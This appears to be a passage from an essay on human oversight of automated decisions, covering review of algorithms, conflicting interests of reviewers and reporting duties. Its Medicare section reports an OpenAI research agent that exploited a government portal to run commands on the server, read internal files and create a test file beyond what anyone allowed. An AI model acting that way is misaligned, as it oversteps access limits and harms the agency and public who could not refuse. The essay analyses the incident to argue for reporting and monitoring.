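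Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the proposal.

The best argument for requiring human oversight is that it gives affected people something to enforce. The Amsterdam drivers won because the law required real human involvement and Uber could not show any. Without that requirement, Uber could simply have admitted that software had dismissed them. An institution that approves a system in advance also judges it by its average performance, whereas the warehouse worker who was training new staff needs somebody to look at his case. MASAI also shows that some oversight works.

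The reply is right that human review should not disappear, but it doesn't answer much of Green's case. Drivers had to sue to find out what Uber's reviewers did, and few people can sue. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025), an editorial introducing a collection of research, describes an analysis of a 2022 EU ruling on profiling at borders. The analysis found that courts struggle to assess the risks of automated systems and to prescribe clear safeguards. MASAI is an example of what Green asks for, because researchers tested people and machine together on more than 100,000 women. The two positions are compatible if the law requires human review and requires whoever relies on it to prove that it works. For the welfare office, a test with planted mistakes, like the one Anthropic ran on approval requests, would be reasonable proof.

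### Whose vote counts

In the flight example so far, the traveller has both cast the vote and lived with the result. In other settings, different people may run the system, vote on its decisions and bear the consequences.

| Decision | Who runs the system | Who votes | Who bears most of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a flight | The assistant's maker | The traveller | The traveller |
| Flying an airliner | The airline | The pilots | The passengers and crew |
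| Reading a mammogram | The screening programme | Radiologists | The woman screened |
| Denying care | The insurer | The insurer's doctor | The patient |
| Firing someone | The employer | A manager | The worker |

Pilots have a strong reason to use their authority well because they share their passengers' fate, but the insurer's doctor does not share the patient's. The approval threshold from the flight example, L/(G + L), can show the effect of this difference. Suppose a correct denial saves the insurer 10 (the gain, G), while a wrong one costs it only 5 (the loss, L) because few patients appeal. A doctor who weighs only the insurer's interests should approve any denial that is more than 33% likely to be correct. If she instead used the patient's loss of 50 as L, she would need to be 83% sure. A doctor using the insurer's threshold could therefore be attentive, well informed and perfectly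 calibrated, and still approve a denial that was probably wrong.

The problem is whose losses the reviewers count, so making them more accurate won't solve it. But letting the affected person decide often fails too. A patient with a veto over denials could claim any treatment at other people's expense, and few workers would approve their own dismissal. They can contribute knowledge, though, because the worker knows why his productivity fell and the patient knows whether she can climb her own stairs. That is a reason to hear from them before the decision takes effect, and then to let them appeal to someone who can reverse it and gains nothing from either outcome. A decision that mostly concerns the person's own body or life, such as whether to have a mammogram at all, should require her consent.

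### The Medicare portal

Sometimes people do not know about a decision that affects them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models had been assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run instructions on the server through the public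 reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

The agent pursued a harmless goal that someone had set for it. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had left some files out of public view, which in effect set a standing rule about who could read them. The agent got around that rule, and neither the staff of Services Australia nor the Australians whose health system the portal describes had a chance to refuse.

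Services Australia's policy on its own use of AI, in a copy published by ANU Cybernetics, requires a human to make the final decisions wherever AI assists with compliance, auditing or decision-making. That policy could not protect the agency from an AI agent that someone else was running. An approval step at OpenAI might have stopped the intrusion, but the person approving would have been from outside Medicare and might have seen only one technical command in a long series.

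The delay also kept the agency from responding. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI has since apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports.

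In November, the government accepted all the recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans to make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their systems, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It also plans to set up a regulator that can evaluate models, oversee security controls and impose significant penalties. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify victims.

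This would make OpenAI answer for something that only OpenAI could have controlled, and a regulator could act for people who will never see an approval request. The two measures address different parts of the 83 days between the intrusion and the email. A duty to report could have shortened the last 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the hole in the portal and the agency did not. OpenAI says that for the first 54 days it did not know what its agent had done, so only better controls on the agent, or better monitoring at OpenAI or the agency, could have helped during that period.
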